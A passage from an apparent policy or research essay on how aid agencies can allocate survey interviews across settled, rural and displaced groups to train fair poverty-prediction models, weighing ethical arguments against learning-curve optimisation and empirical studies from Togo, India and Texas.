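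With a floor of 380, the example agency would interview 380 displaced, 380 remote rural and 1,240 settled households. A displaced household would be 4.9 times as likely to enter the sample as a settled one, although nobody had judged it 4.9 times as important. If the budget fell to 1,455 interviews, as in the earlier example, the floors would stay the same and the ratio would rise to about 8.7. A floor therefore protects small groups when money is short, but the result depends heavily on how many groups the planners list. Two thousand interviews can cover five groups at 380 each but not six, and a wealthy minority listed as a separate group gets the same guarantee as people in a camp.

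The argument from redress looks backwards. If earlier surveys left people out, the next one should make up for it. Suppose the example agency ran two rounds of 2,000 interviews that missed displaced people completely and now plans a third. For displaced people to make up 5% of all 6,000 interviews, the new round must include 300 of them, almost as many as the multiplier of 4 provides. But redress has an end point. In the fourth round, the agency could go back to 100. (In practice the old interviews lose value as they age, so the agency might reasonably stop before the books balanced.)

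Parfit points out that arguments of this kind may show that nobody deserved an advantage without showing that anyone has a duty to undo it. If a gust of wind unevenly scatters goods that someone was about to share out equally, people who think inequality is bad in itself see a reason to redistribute them. People who think only that a distributor must act fairly may see none, because nobody distributed the goods. An agency that left camps out of its own surveys because they were expensive to reach has acted as a distributor, so it has a reason to make amends on both views. A team that downloads someone else's skewed survey is closer to the person whose goods the wind scattered, at least until it uses the data to decide who gets aid.

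### Impartiality

Most aid organisations would justify their priorities by citing impartiality rather than philosophy. The Red Cross proclaimed impartiality as one of its seven fundamental principles in Vienna in 1965. The principle bars discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or politics, and commits the movement to relieving suffering, "giving priority to the most urgent cases of distress". The version in the ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* adds that need alone should guide relief to individuals.

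*The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, Jean Pictet's commentary for general readers, treats non-discrimination and proportionality, or aid according to need, as separate principles. Pictet illustrates proportionality with a picnicker who has two pieces of bread left over and meets two travellers, one who has just eaten and one who has had nothing all day. The hungry traveller should get both pieces. An agency that stresses non-discrimination could defend the equal chances of proportional sampling, while one that stresses proportionality could defend sending interviewers where distress is greatest.

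The historian Joël Glasman, in *The invention of impartiality*, thinks the two parts of impartiality contradict each other, because one treats people as equal and the other requires aid workers to rank them. Glasman also shows that they have different origins. The Geneva Convention of 1864 required armies to care for the wounded of any nation, and Pictet added proportionality in a thesis published in 1955, drawing on how military doctors sorted casualties. On Glasman's account, the addition also helped the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compete for authority with the national Red Cross societies, because the ICRC had no population of its own and could claim that only it was able to weigh everyone's suffering.

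The contradiction seems less serious once the agency distinguishes interviews from aid. Pictet defines discrimination as treating people worse solely because they belong to some category, and sums up proportionality as "for equal suffering, equal assistance", with more for those who suffer more. Both concern how aid is distributed. Suppose a model misses 40% of poor displaced households and 20% of equally poor settled ones. Households with the same need then have different chances of getting help, which violates both parts of the impartiality principle. Impartiality therefore supports extra interviews with displaced people, but only if they would close the gap. This is probably the best ethical argument for over-sampling, because it doesn't require favouring displaced people.

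Impartiality also matters when an agency inherits data that reflects other people's priorities. Haas warns that a model trained mostly on digitally visible or historically well-funded groups will tend to serve them better than others who may need aid just as much. Pictet describes the same pattern in donations. After a dam collapsed at Fréjus in France, the public gave millions of francs for two or three thousand victims, while a simultaneous appeal for hundreds of thousands of displaced people in the Far East raised very little. Pictet concluded that the Red Cross should restore the balance by seeking money for people who otherwise receive nothing. An agency could likewise spend its survey budget on interviews where nobody else has collected data.

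That rule would address gaps in the data, however, and these do not always match need. HumSet has far more data on Syria than on Venezuela, so a rule that favoured the less documented crisis would direct the next round of tagging to Venezuela even if conditions in Syria were worse.

Glasman would object more fundamentally, because he distrusts the assumption that agencies can calculate suffering at all. Pictet did hold that charity requires knowledge, and that applying proportionality in full would require knowing everything. But an agency that uses an AI system to rank households by predicted poverty has already decided to calculate. If displaced people were left out of the training data, the system would still rank them, but less reliably.

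### Leaving no one behind

In the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, adopted in 2015, UN member states pledged to leave no one behind and to try to reach those furthest behind first. The first commitment suggests a minimum for every group, and the second suggests an order of priority. A planner with 2,000 interviews cannot give each of eight groups a minimum of 380, and so cannot fully honour both commitments.

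Tamagnone and colleagues cite the pledge as a reason for building their classifier of humanitarian reports, and they want such tools to help break data down by more than gender, geography and age. Each added breakdown makes the groups smaller. If the 308 displaced households in the equity-weighted sample split evenly between camps and towns, and again between households headed by men and by women, each of the four groups would have 77 households and a margin of error of about 11 points. That is wider than the margin for all displaced people under representative sampling.

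Recent humanitarian writing asks for better coverage but offers little guidance on sample sizes. In August 2025, Haas called on organisations to check training data for gaps in representation, but also noted that agencies are generally bound to collect no more personal data than they need, so they need a reason each time they interview more displaced people. World Vision calls for human oversight of aid decisions, usable ways to appeal, regular review and training in how AI works. None of these is a sampling rule, and several of the groups of children it is concerned about, such as those without reliable phone access, may be missing from the sampling frame. Haas and World Vision make a good case that existing data neglect some people, but an agency that agrees still has to decide how to allocate its own sample.

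### Equality that leaves everyone worse off

An agency might decide that fairness means equal results and penalise any difference between groups. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, show how this can go wrong. In their notation, M_k is the model's performance for group k, and higher is better. One possible score for a sampling plan adds up the performances and subtracts a penalty for each group's distance from the average M̄:

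score = the sum over all groups of (M_k − b × |M_k − M̄|)

This version gives every group a priority weight of 1, and b sets the severity of the penalty. Suppose one plan produces performances of (1, 1, 1) for three groups and another produces (2, 3, 4). The first plan scores 3, with no penalty. The second has a total of 9 and an average of 3, so the groups' distances from the average are 1, 0 and 1, and its score is 9 − 2b. If b is greater than 3, the agency will choose the first plan, even though it is worse for every group.

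Parfit calls the general problem the Levelling Down Objection. People who think inequality is bad in itself must admit that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even if it helped no blind person. They can say it would be far worse overall, but many people find even that admission absurd. An aid agency is unlikely to make its model worse on purpose, but it could do so by accident if a donor required equal error rates and the quickest way to comply was to cut interviews in the towns until the model did as badly there as in the camps.

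The Priority View avoids this because it does not count the gap itself. Cai and colleagues give a formula that behaves the same way, in which the agency adds up a concave function of each group's performance, such as the logarithm. Any change that helps every group raises the score. With natural logarithms, (1, 1, 1) scores 0 and (2, 3, 4) scores 0.69 + 1.10 + 1.39, or about 3.18. A gain still counts for more when a group's performance starts low, because a concave function rises more and more slowly. Raising a group from 2 to 3 adds 0.41, while raising another from 4 to 5 adds only 0.22. The plans (2, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 3) have the same total, but the equal plan scores higher, at 3.30 against 3.18.

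A concave sum gives priority to groups for whom the model performs badly, who may not be the poorest. An agency that also cares about need can multiply each group's term by a priority weight. As Cai and colleagues note, a group can deserve a high weight even if the model already performs well for it. The agency must also choose how sharply the function bends. A logarithm is no more morally justified than a square root, but the two can give different results when one group gains at another's expense.

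### Whether being counted is a benefit

These arguments all concern how well people's lives go or how well a model serves them, and none directly concerns how many people the agency interviews. If the learning curve for displaced people has flattened by 100 interviews, another 208 will help nobody. The objection is that priority belongs to results, and that an agency that treats a larger sample as a form of justice has confused an input with the outcome it wanted. Wang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about public health, calling fair data an essential first step that does not guarantee fair decisions.

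For training data, the objection is sound: greater need can justify a higher priority weight, but not by itself a multiplier.

Defenders of over-sampling can reply that data have uses beyond one model. Governments plan budgets from poverty figures, and a group that the national survey leaves out has no figure to cite. Before the separate refugee survey in Ethiopia, an official could not have learned from the national survey whether refugees were poorer than their neighbours, however well any AI system worked. Some people also regard inclusion as a right. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, uses that language and covers both the collection of data and its breakdown by group.

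The reply is sound, but it justifies only a limited number of interviews. A group is visible enough for most planning and advocacy once a survey can estimate its poverty rate to within five percentage points, which takes about 380 well-spread interviews. Going from 380 to 667 would narrow the margin of error by just over one point, so the case for the extra 287 interviews has to rest mainly on how much they improve the model.

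## The case for choosing the sample by its effect on the model

Proportional and equity-weighted sampling both set sample sizes from what planners know about the groups, such as population shares or poverty rates, in the hope that a good model will result. An agency cannot work out from those figures how much 287 more interviews would improve its model. On the third view, these rules are proxies, and planners should choose the sample by its effect on the model. They would do this by deciding how much better performance for each group is worth, estimating how performance changes with more data and what the data cost, and then calculating how much data to collect from each group.

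Neyman applied a similar idea to survey averages in 1934. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to machine learning, as did Cai and colleagues in 2022.

### Four countries and a budget of 1,000

Cai and colleagues write the planner's problem as

maximise a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … while keeping c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … within the budget

Here n_k is the number of examples from group k, c_k is the cost of each example, M_k is the model's performance on the group, and a_k is the group's priority weight. M_k depends on the whole sample because data about one group can improve the model's performance on another.

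In their illustration, a researcher wants a model to detect deforestation in satellite images of four countries. Labelling an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 everywhere else. Performance in country 1 follows the learning curve

M₁ = √(n₁ + 0.3n₂ + 0.3n₃ + 0.3n₄)

Each extra image therefore helps less than the one before, and a foreign image helps 30% as much as a domestic one. Countries 3 and 4 have matching curves. In country 2, a domestic image helps only half as much.

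| Plan | Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Representative (by land area) | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
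| Best with a weight of 1.5 on country 4 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 21.2 |

The plan with the best average performance uses no images from countries 2 and 3. Images from country 2 improve the model too little. One more image from country 3 would help about 15% more than one from country 1, but it costs twice as much. The model still performs better in country 2 than it would under equal sampling, because the researcher can afford 1,000 images instead of 800, but it performs worse in country 3.

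Most of the improvement comes from avoiding the expensive country. If every image cost 1, the best plan would take 333 images from each of countries 1, 3 and 4. It would beat equal sampling by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 in the original example. An agency that knows its interview costs but not its learning curves could therefore get part of the benefit.

The plan also depends heavily on the assumption that foreign images are worth 30% of domestic ones. If they were worth nothing, the model would be useless in countries 2 and 3. The researcher would need test images from both countries to check the assumption. A researcher who followed the maximin rule would choose equal performance anyway, because its lowest score is 18.8, compared with 17.3 for this plan.

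### Priority weights and multipliers

The researcher might count an improvement in country 4 as worth 1.5 times the same improvement elsewhere, perhaps because earlier studies neglected that country. The best plan would then take 857 images from country 4 instead of 500, and 143 from country 1 instead of 500.

A priority weight of 1.5 has this large effect because, on a square-root curve, the gain from an extra image is inversely proportional to current performance. The researcher should therefore keep moving images to country 4 until M₄ is 1.5 times M₁, which happens when M₄ is 30 and M₁ is 20. Those scores require 900 and 400 units of effective data. Since each country also benefits from the other's images, country 4 ends up with six times as many images as country 1. It is also half the size, so a square kilometre there is 12 times as likely to enter the sample.

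The multiplier can also be zero. Under these curves, even if the researcher weights country 2 twice as heavily as the others, the best plan includes none of its images. It includes some only when the weight exceeds about 2.4.

These weights apply to each group's average performance, regardless of the group's size. If the example agency gave its three groups equal weights, it would count each displaced household 16 times as heavily as a settled one. To count all households equally, it would have to weight each group by its share of the population.

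### Buying data in batches

If the planner knows the learning curves and they show diminishing returns, standard optimisation software can find the best allocation. Planners rarely know the curves in advance, so Cai and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm. The planner starts with a small sample and estimates how much spending the next $100 on each group would raise the weighted total. The planner then spends the $100 on the group with the largest estimated gain, retrains the model, updates the estimates and repeats until the money runs out. This requires only the slope of each curve at the current sample size.

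They prove that the algorithm finds the best allocation, to within the size of a batch, under three conditions: more data always helps but with diminishing returns, the planner's score is a weighted sum of group performances, and data from one group does not change what another group gains from its own data. Training a separate model for each group meets the last condition. Under these conditions, each batch has a fixed value and each successive batch from the same group is worth less, so a planner who always chooses the most valuable batch available ends up with the most valuable set.

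A single model trained on everyone usually breaks the last condition. In random trials with two to ten groups that shared data, the greedy answer still converged on the best one as the batches shrank. But these trials used only square-root and logarithmic curves, which always show diminishing returns. If the first 50 interviews with nomads didn't improve a model at all and the next 50 improved it a great deal, the greedy algorithm might never select nomads.

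Cai and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulated genomes. They trained separate models for people of European and African ancestry to predict who would develop a disease, so that doctors could treat people at high risk. They deliberately made the disease easier to predict from African genomes. As the sample for a group grew from 500 to 5,000, the average benefit per person rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African-ancestry group and from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European-ancestry group.

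Always sampling from the worse-served group meant selecting only European data, which gave up a large gain for a very small one. The greedy algorithm came close to the best attainable results across a wide range of priority weights. Raising the weight on African ancestry from 1 to 1.5 made almost no difference because further gains for that group had become hard to achieve. In the deforestation example, the same weight increased the number of images from one country by 70%.

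### How average accuracy can favour small groups

Over-sampling can be worthwhile even for an agency that counts every household equally. Rolf and colleagues approximate a model's error on group g as

error_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term is the error that only data from the group itself can reduce, and σ_g² sets its size. The second term falls as the total sample n grows, regardless of which groups the data come from. The last term is the error that remains no matter how much data is added. The exponent p determines how quickly the first term falls as the group's own sample n_g grows. Doubling n_g halves that term if p is 1, but reduces it by only 13% if p is 0.2.

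With a fixed total, the planner can change only the first term. Writing γ_g for a group's population share, the part of the average error that depends on the allocation is the sum of γ_g σ_g² / n_g^p over all groups. One more interview in group g reduces this sum by about

p γ_g σ_g² / n_g^(p+1)

If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, the planner could lower the average error by moving an interview. At the best allocation it must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that

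n_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If σ² is the same for all three groups in the example country, 2,000 interviews divide as follows:

| p | Settled | Remote rural | Displaced | Multiplier for displaced people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,188 | 515 | 297 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,347 | 441 | 212 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1,485 | 368 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 1,588 | 308 | 105 | 1.1 |

(Rounding pushes the last row to 2,001.)

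When p is 1, this allocation is almost the same as the one that multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 produced, even though nobody has given displaced people priority. The settled group already has so many interviews that the last few hardly help. The hundredth displaced household helps far more, even after allowing for how few people benefit. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when σ² is equal across groups, every group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share.

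The case weakens as p falls. When p is very small, a given improvement requires a fixed percentage increase in a group's sample, so the value of an extra interview is inversely proportional to the number already done. That almost exactly cancels the advantage of being a small group, and the best allocation is close to population shares. The best allocation also improves less on proportional sampling, removing 24% of the error that the planner can influence when p is 1 but only about 0.3% when p is 0.2.

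The formula also shows when each fixed rule would be right. Proportional sampling is best for an agency that counts households equally, if σ² is equal across groups and p is close to zero. Equal sampling is best for an agency that counts each group's average equally, if σ² is equal across groups.

The same derivation can include priority weights and costs. The planner multiplies γ_g σ_g² by the group's priority weight, divides by the cost of an interview, then raises the result to the power 1/(p+1). Giving displaced households a priority weight of 4 produces a multiplier of 8 when p is 1 and about 4.1 when p is 0.02. Costs may have the opposite effect. If interviews with displaced people cost twice as much as the others, the best number falls from 297 to 198 when p is 1.

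The assumption of equal σ² matters most when p is small. If the patterns among displaced households were simpler, so that their σ² was half that of the other groups, the best plan at p = 0.2 would include only 85 of these households, fewer than proportional sampling would.

### Five datasets and ten pilots

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, none of them humanitarian. The models classified pictures of animals and vehicles, diagnosed skin lesions in younger and older patients, predicted star ratings for history and fantasy books, predicted which students would complete online courses, and predicted the incomes of men and women. For each dataset, the team fixed the size of the training set and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent.

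Average error barely changed across the middle range of shares, while the errors for individual groups changed considerably. Average error rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, or when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. This supports moderate over-sampling. An agency could shift a good deal of its sample towards a small group with little effect on overall accuracy, provided it kept enough data from the other groups.

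When the sample is already fixed, developers can apply correction weights during training so that examples from under-represented groups count for more. In these experiments, weighting helped most when a group's share was tiny. It made little difference to the models for online courses and incomes, and it increased the error for book ratings. The make-up of the training data affected performance more consistently than weighting did.

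The team then fitted the error formula to the results and estimated a separate p for each group:

| Dataset | Groups | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Animals, vehicles | 0.47, 0.54 |
| Skin lesions | Aged 55 or over, under 55 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Book ratings | History, fantasy | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Online courses | At most secondary education, more | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Incomes | Women, men | 0.02, 0.21 |

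Eight of the ten estimates of p are about 0.2 or lower, and at those values the formula gives shares close to population shares. The argument from average accuracy is therefore much weaker in these data than the example with p equal to 1 suggests. The formula also requires the same p for every group, but the estimates differ within each dataset. When p differs between groups, the best shares also depend on the total sample size.

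The estimates are also uncertain. A curve that falls very slowly towards zero can look much like one that drops quickly to a high floor, but the two would lead to different allocations. For fantasy books, the estimated floor was essentially zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the fit could barely distinguish between the two curves.

Extra data sometimes made a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images used for training, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Removing that study raised the model's score for ranking malignant lesions above harmless ones in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

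The experiment closest to an agency's real problem simulated a pilot study on book ratings. The team drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves, and chose each genre's share of a new sample to minimise the larger of the two forecast errors. They repeated this with ten different pilots. On average, the method gave a lower worst-genre error than either proportional or equal sampling, without increasing the overall error.

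However, the recommended shares varied widely between pilots. For a new sample of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.00002 to 0.82. An agency would run one pilot rather than ten, so it could not tell whether its result was misleading. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such estimates as one signal among many.

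### Later versions

Tae and Whang (2020) had separately developed a similar method in *Slice Tuner*. Their system fits a learning curve to each group and uses the curves to calculate the best purchases within a budget, with an adjustable penalty for groups whose error is above average. Planning all the purchases at once tended to overshoot. In a test on pictures of clothing with a budget of 6,000, the one-off plan bought 2,203 examples of one category, while versions that re-estimated the curves between batches bought 1,239 to 1,495 and ended with lower error. Updating also helped with very small groups. When each category started with 30 pictures, the curves were visibly noisy, but the method still achieved an error of 0.475, compared with 0.508 for equal sampling.

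Developers of large language models now use the same reasoning to mix text from different sources, such as books and computer code. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits curves to small training runs and then solves for the mixture to use in a large one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the weights for how much each result matters from the training mixture that best achieves those results. This is easier for developers than for agencies, because developers can try many mixtures of text they already hold, while an agency has to pay for interviews before it can see how they affect the model.

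The best mixture for a language model also changes with the scale of training. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a simple model that helps explain why. In its most basic version, a learner can handle any kind of situation it has met before. Suppose 90% of cases are of one kind and 10% are of another. After two training examples, a learner trained in those proportions is expected to handle 91% of new cases, against 75% for one trained on equal shares. After ten examples, the learner trained on equal shares does better, at 99.9% against 96.5%. Real models generalise between situations, which this one cannot do, but it suggests that an agency whose budget has been cut should not assume last year's shares are still the best ones.

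*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) fixes the exponent at one half without using learning curves, allows for higher costs in places that are hard to reach, and tests the resulting plans on data from Togo, India and the United States. If all interviews cost the same, its scoring rule would give the example agency the sample in the p = 0.5 row of the table above, with 212 displaced households.

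Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, consider planners who can choose where to recruit but not which people they get there. In their example, 25% of a state's population is physically active. A rural clinic's patients match this and cost $2 each to measure, while an urban clinic's patients are 80% active and cost $1. With $1,000, the best plan for estimating the state's average body mass index takes 424 people from the rural clinic and 152 from the urban one. After correction for the imbalance, this sample is worth about 529 people drawn from the state at random. Spending the whole budget at the rural clinic would buy a sample of 500 that matches the population. Matching therefore gives up only about 6% of the effective sample in this example, although Harding and colleagues describe it as potentially far from optimal.

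### Can agencies estimate the curves?

The main practical difficulty is that measuring a learning curve takes a lot of test data. In their genome simulation, Cai and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 simulated people per group. Tae and Whang set aside 500 examples per group, which would use 1,500 of the example agency's 2,000 interviews.

Suppose the model is wrong about 25% of displaced households. If p is 0.2, doubling the number of these households in the training data would reduce the error rate to about 22% at best. With the 20 displaced households in a proportional test sample, the margin of error is 19 percentage points, and even with 500 it is nearly four. Comparing two models on the same households cancels some of that noise, but 20 households would still be too few to detect a three-point change.

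Agencies could avoid some of the cost by reusing old surveys. A team can train models on progressively larger parts of an existing dataset and draw the learning curves without new interviews. This may work well for settled households, but if the old surveys left out displaced people, the agency can't use them to draw the curve it most needs. Using a curve from a camp in another country would mean assuming, without evidence, that it applies to this population too.

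Another obstacle is that the greedy algorithm needs results from one batch before it can choose the next. This suits phone surveys and the labelling of satellite images or reports, but Betti and colleagues point out that teams that visit households usually have to plan the whole survey in advance. An agency that surveys the same country every six months could treat each round as a batch, although the population may have moved between rounds.

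The curves may also break the usual assumptions that error falls as data are added and that returns steadily diminish. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, found that about 14% of learning curves on tabular data significantly violated at least one of these assumptions. The rate was 1.9% for gradient boosting and 3.0% for random forests, which both combine many decision trees, but 27.9% for a basic neural network. An agency that uses tree-based models on phone records can therefore be fairly comfortable assuming diminishing returns. These curves were for whole datasets, though, and there is less evidence about how one group's data affect the model's error for another. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) calls it unclear how to model learning curves by both sample size and demographics, and assumes that a group benefits only from its own data.

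Supporters can fairly reply that planners do not need precise curves. Average error was nearly flat across the middle range of allocations in Rolf's experiments, so a moderately wrong allocation would raise it only slightly. Fixed rules also depend on unstated assumptions about the curves. An agency could calculate the best allocation under several plausible curves and see whether the results agree. In the example, with equal costs and equal σ², the best allocation for any p from 0.2 to 1 includes between 147 and 297 displaced households, which is more than the proportional 100. Halving their σ² lowers the bottom of that range to 85, which is below 100. The decision to over-sample may therefore depend on whether displaced households are easier or harder to learn about than settled ones, which the agency can find out only by training and testing models on real displaced households.

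## Whether over-sampling reduces errors for the groups sampled

The first test of over-sampling on a humanitarian system used data from a cash programme in Togo, and sampling more heavily from the worst-served regions made almost no difference. Later studies of satellite maps, phone locations and medical images found that extra data about a group sometimes helps a good deal and sometimes not at all. A group's small size and a high error rate in the current model are both weak predictors of whether extra data will help.

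### The Togo cash programme

In March 2020 Togo's government imposed a lockdown that cost many informal workers their income, and launched the Novissi programme to pay people through their phones. After a pilot around Lomé, the capital, it extended the payments to 100 of the country's poorest cantons, aiming to reach 60,000 of the poorest people. Officials used satellite images to find the poorest areas and a model trained on phone records to find the poorest subscribers in them. Tan and colleagues report that this worked much better than conventional geographic targeting and created no substantial disparities by gender or ethnicity, but the model's performance differed between regions.

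Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, tested whether choosing different households to interview would have improved the phone model. They linked 4,595 households from a 2018 survey of daily consumption to phone records. They kept 1,149 households for testing and treated the other 3,446 as a pool from which a planner collects labels in rounds. After each round, they retrained the model and used a rule to choose the next households.

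Three of the rules sampled more heavily from regions where the model performed poorly. The first gave every household in a region a sampling weight proportional to 1 − A, where A is the model's accuracy in that region. The second used the size of the region's errors, and the third compared the fraction of people the model classed as poor with the fraction who were poor. Two further rules selected individual households for which the model's predictions were uncertain, regardless of region. The team ran each rule 50 times and compared it with picking households at random.

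Random selection did about as well as any of the sampling rules. The rules that favoured weak regions hardly changed accuracy in the worst-served region, the largest regional error or the total disparity between regions. One uncertainty rule increased precision, the fraction of selected people who are poor, by about 1%. But it reduced recall, the fraction of poor people selected, so it would have caused more exclusion errors.

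Soman and colleagues conclude that a well-run random survey may be close to the best training data for such models. This supports proportional sampling and counts against choosing samples in response to a model's errors. Their work does not fully test choosing a sample by its effect, however, because none of the rules involved estimating a learning curve, and the worst-served region isn't necessarily where another interview would help most.

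The rules were also mild. If the model were right about 70% of households in one region and 80% in another, the accuracy rule would give them weights of 0.30 and 0.20, so the first region's weight would be only 1.5 times the second's. Every rule drew on the same pool and ended with the same 3,446 households, so a benefit could appear only at smaller sample sizes.

The groups were regions, each containing rich and poor households, so the result does not establish whether over-sampling would reduce errors for displaced people or nomads. The team assumed that every interview cost the same, which is more realistic for phone surveys than for visits to remote villages. The data covered only households with phone records, so the study cannot show what would help people without phones.

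### Satellite maps with unequal travel costs

Betti and colleagues dropped the assumption that every region costs the same to survey. They imagined an agency that has already surveyed part of a country and has a little money left for more. Surveying new regions costs more than returning to the same ones, because the agency has to train interviewers and pay for their travel.

The team predicted consumption per person in Indian villages and towns from satellite images, starting with 2,000 labels from 10 of 28 states. For Togo, it started with 500 labels from two of five regions, but these measured soil acidity, so the result is only indirectly relevant to poverty. The table gives the average R² over ten runs. R² is the fraction of the variation in the labels that the model accounts for, and a value of zero means the model does no better than guessing the average label.

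| Place and extra budget | Before | Same regions again | Cheapest places first | Random places | Balanced by region | Balanced by type of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 500 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| India, 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| India, 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| India, 5,000 | 0.13 | not possible | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
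| Togo, 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

At a budget of 2,000 in India, balancing the sample across states gave an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for sampling more from the original ten states. Choosing places at random gave 0.29, so most of the improvement came from sampling beyond those ten. The remaining 0.04 is within the ordinary variation between runs, since the random results had a standard deviation of 0.06. At a budget of 1,000, random sampling did better on average than balanced sampling, whose results varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.27).

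Collecting as many cheap labels as possible was usually a poor strategy. But the gains from optimised sampling in Togo shrank as distant regions became more expensive to sample, because the same budget bought fewer labels.

Togo's agriculture ministry covers only 2,000 households in its annual farm survey, and additions were planned for 2026. Betti and colleagues recommend balancing by type of image when the ministry adds households, but they advise testing the method on related data first, because the survey measures different things from the experiment.

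These results give some support to choosing a sample by its likely effect on the model, but less to equity-weighted sampling, because the method spreads data over the country without favouring poor places. The team also reported accuracy only for the country as a whole, so the figures do not show whether errors fell in the newly sampled states. An agency can reasonably conclude that it should survey whole regions it has left out, but not that a region with plenty of interviews needs more because its people are poor.

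Artificial data may not fill such gaps. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) tests a model that generates extra survey records using information about the local context. The model's errors on socioeconomic variables such as wealth, income and education increased when the training sample contained only urban households, and the local context could not fully make up for the missing rural interviews.

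### Movement predictions in Texas

Over-sampling has succeeded most clearly in a commercial kind of prediction. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used phone location data to predict which shops, clinics and other places people would visit next. They counted a prediction as correct if the model's top 20 guesses included at least one place the person visited in the following week. An audit of 4.9 million phone users in Texas suggested the model worked best for White users and worst for Black users.

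The team then built training sets for one Texas county in batches of 1,000 people, giving each group g a sampling weight proportional to

[z_g × (x_g + 1)]^(−β)

Here z_g is the model's current accuracy for the group and x_g is the number of its members already in the sample. When β is 0, everyone has the same chance of selection. When β is 100, nearly every new place goes to the group with the lowest product of accuracy and headcount. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

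| Group | Network model, β = 0 | Network model, β = 100 | Transformer, β = 0 | Transformer, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6 | 52.3 | 29.9 | 29.7 |
| Hispanic | 48.8 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| Black | 46.4 | 48.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Asian | 45.0 | 47.4 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Everyone | 50.1 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

Over-sampling improved the network model, which links people to the places they visit, by 2.4 percentage points for the Asian group and 1.7 for the Black group, well beyond the random variation. The model's overall accuracy did not fall. With the same people sampled in the same way, the transformer, which learns from the order of each person's visits, gained 0.3 points or less for these groups, close to what chance could produce. In both models, the gaps narrowed most in the early batches, when data were scarce.

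The method reacts to accuracy but comes close to sampling every group equally. With β at 100, it keeps evening out the product of accuracy and headcount across groups. The network model's final accuracies are between 47% and 52%, so the headcounts should end up within about 10% of each other, as long as the pool holds enough people from every group. The study therefore supports giving small groups far more than their population share, but it does not show that reacting to errors works better than taking equal numbers from the start.

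The group labels are a larger problem, because nobody had asked these phone users their race. The team sorted them into four clusters by their patterns of movement, forced the clusters to match census proportions and named them after racial groups. Because the people in each cluster move alike, these clusters are an unusually favourable case for group sampling. Real racial groups in the same county probably overlap more in how they travel, so over-sampling them might help less.

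### Predicting which groups will benefit

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, examined why extra data helps some groups and not others. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they took a model trained on a random part of the data and fine-tuned it on eleven mixtures of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

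Straight lines fitted to each group's accuracy against its share of the data had slopes from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy for a group rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0 to 100%. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not they appeared in the fine-tuning data. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when it had been trained on none of that source's pictures.

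Three common assumptions failed to predict these differences. Under-represented groups did not reliably gain from a larger share of the data. Patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, yet fine-tuning on more of their X-rays brought no improvement. Some of the groups that the original model served worst also gained almost nothing. A lopsided base rate within a group was no better at predicting whether it would gain. Rolf's earlier experiments also found that groups responded very differently to extra data, but they did not provide an explanation that a planner could use in advance.

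Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers before making its prediction, and inputs with similar lists get similar predictions. If the lists for older and younger patients with the same diagnosis overlap almost completely, what the network learns from one group also works for the other. The network needs examples from both groups if their lists form separate clusters.

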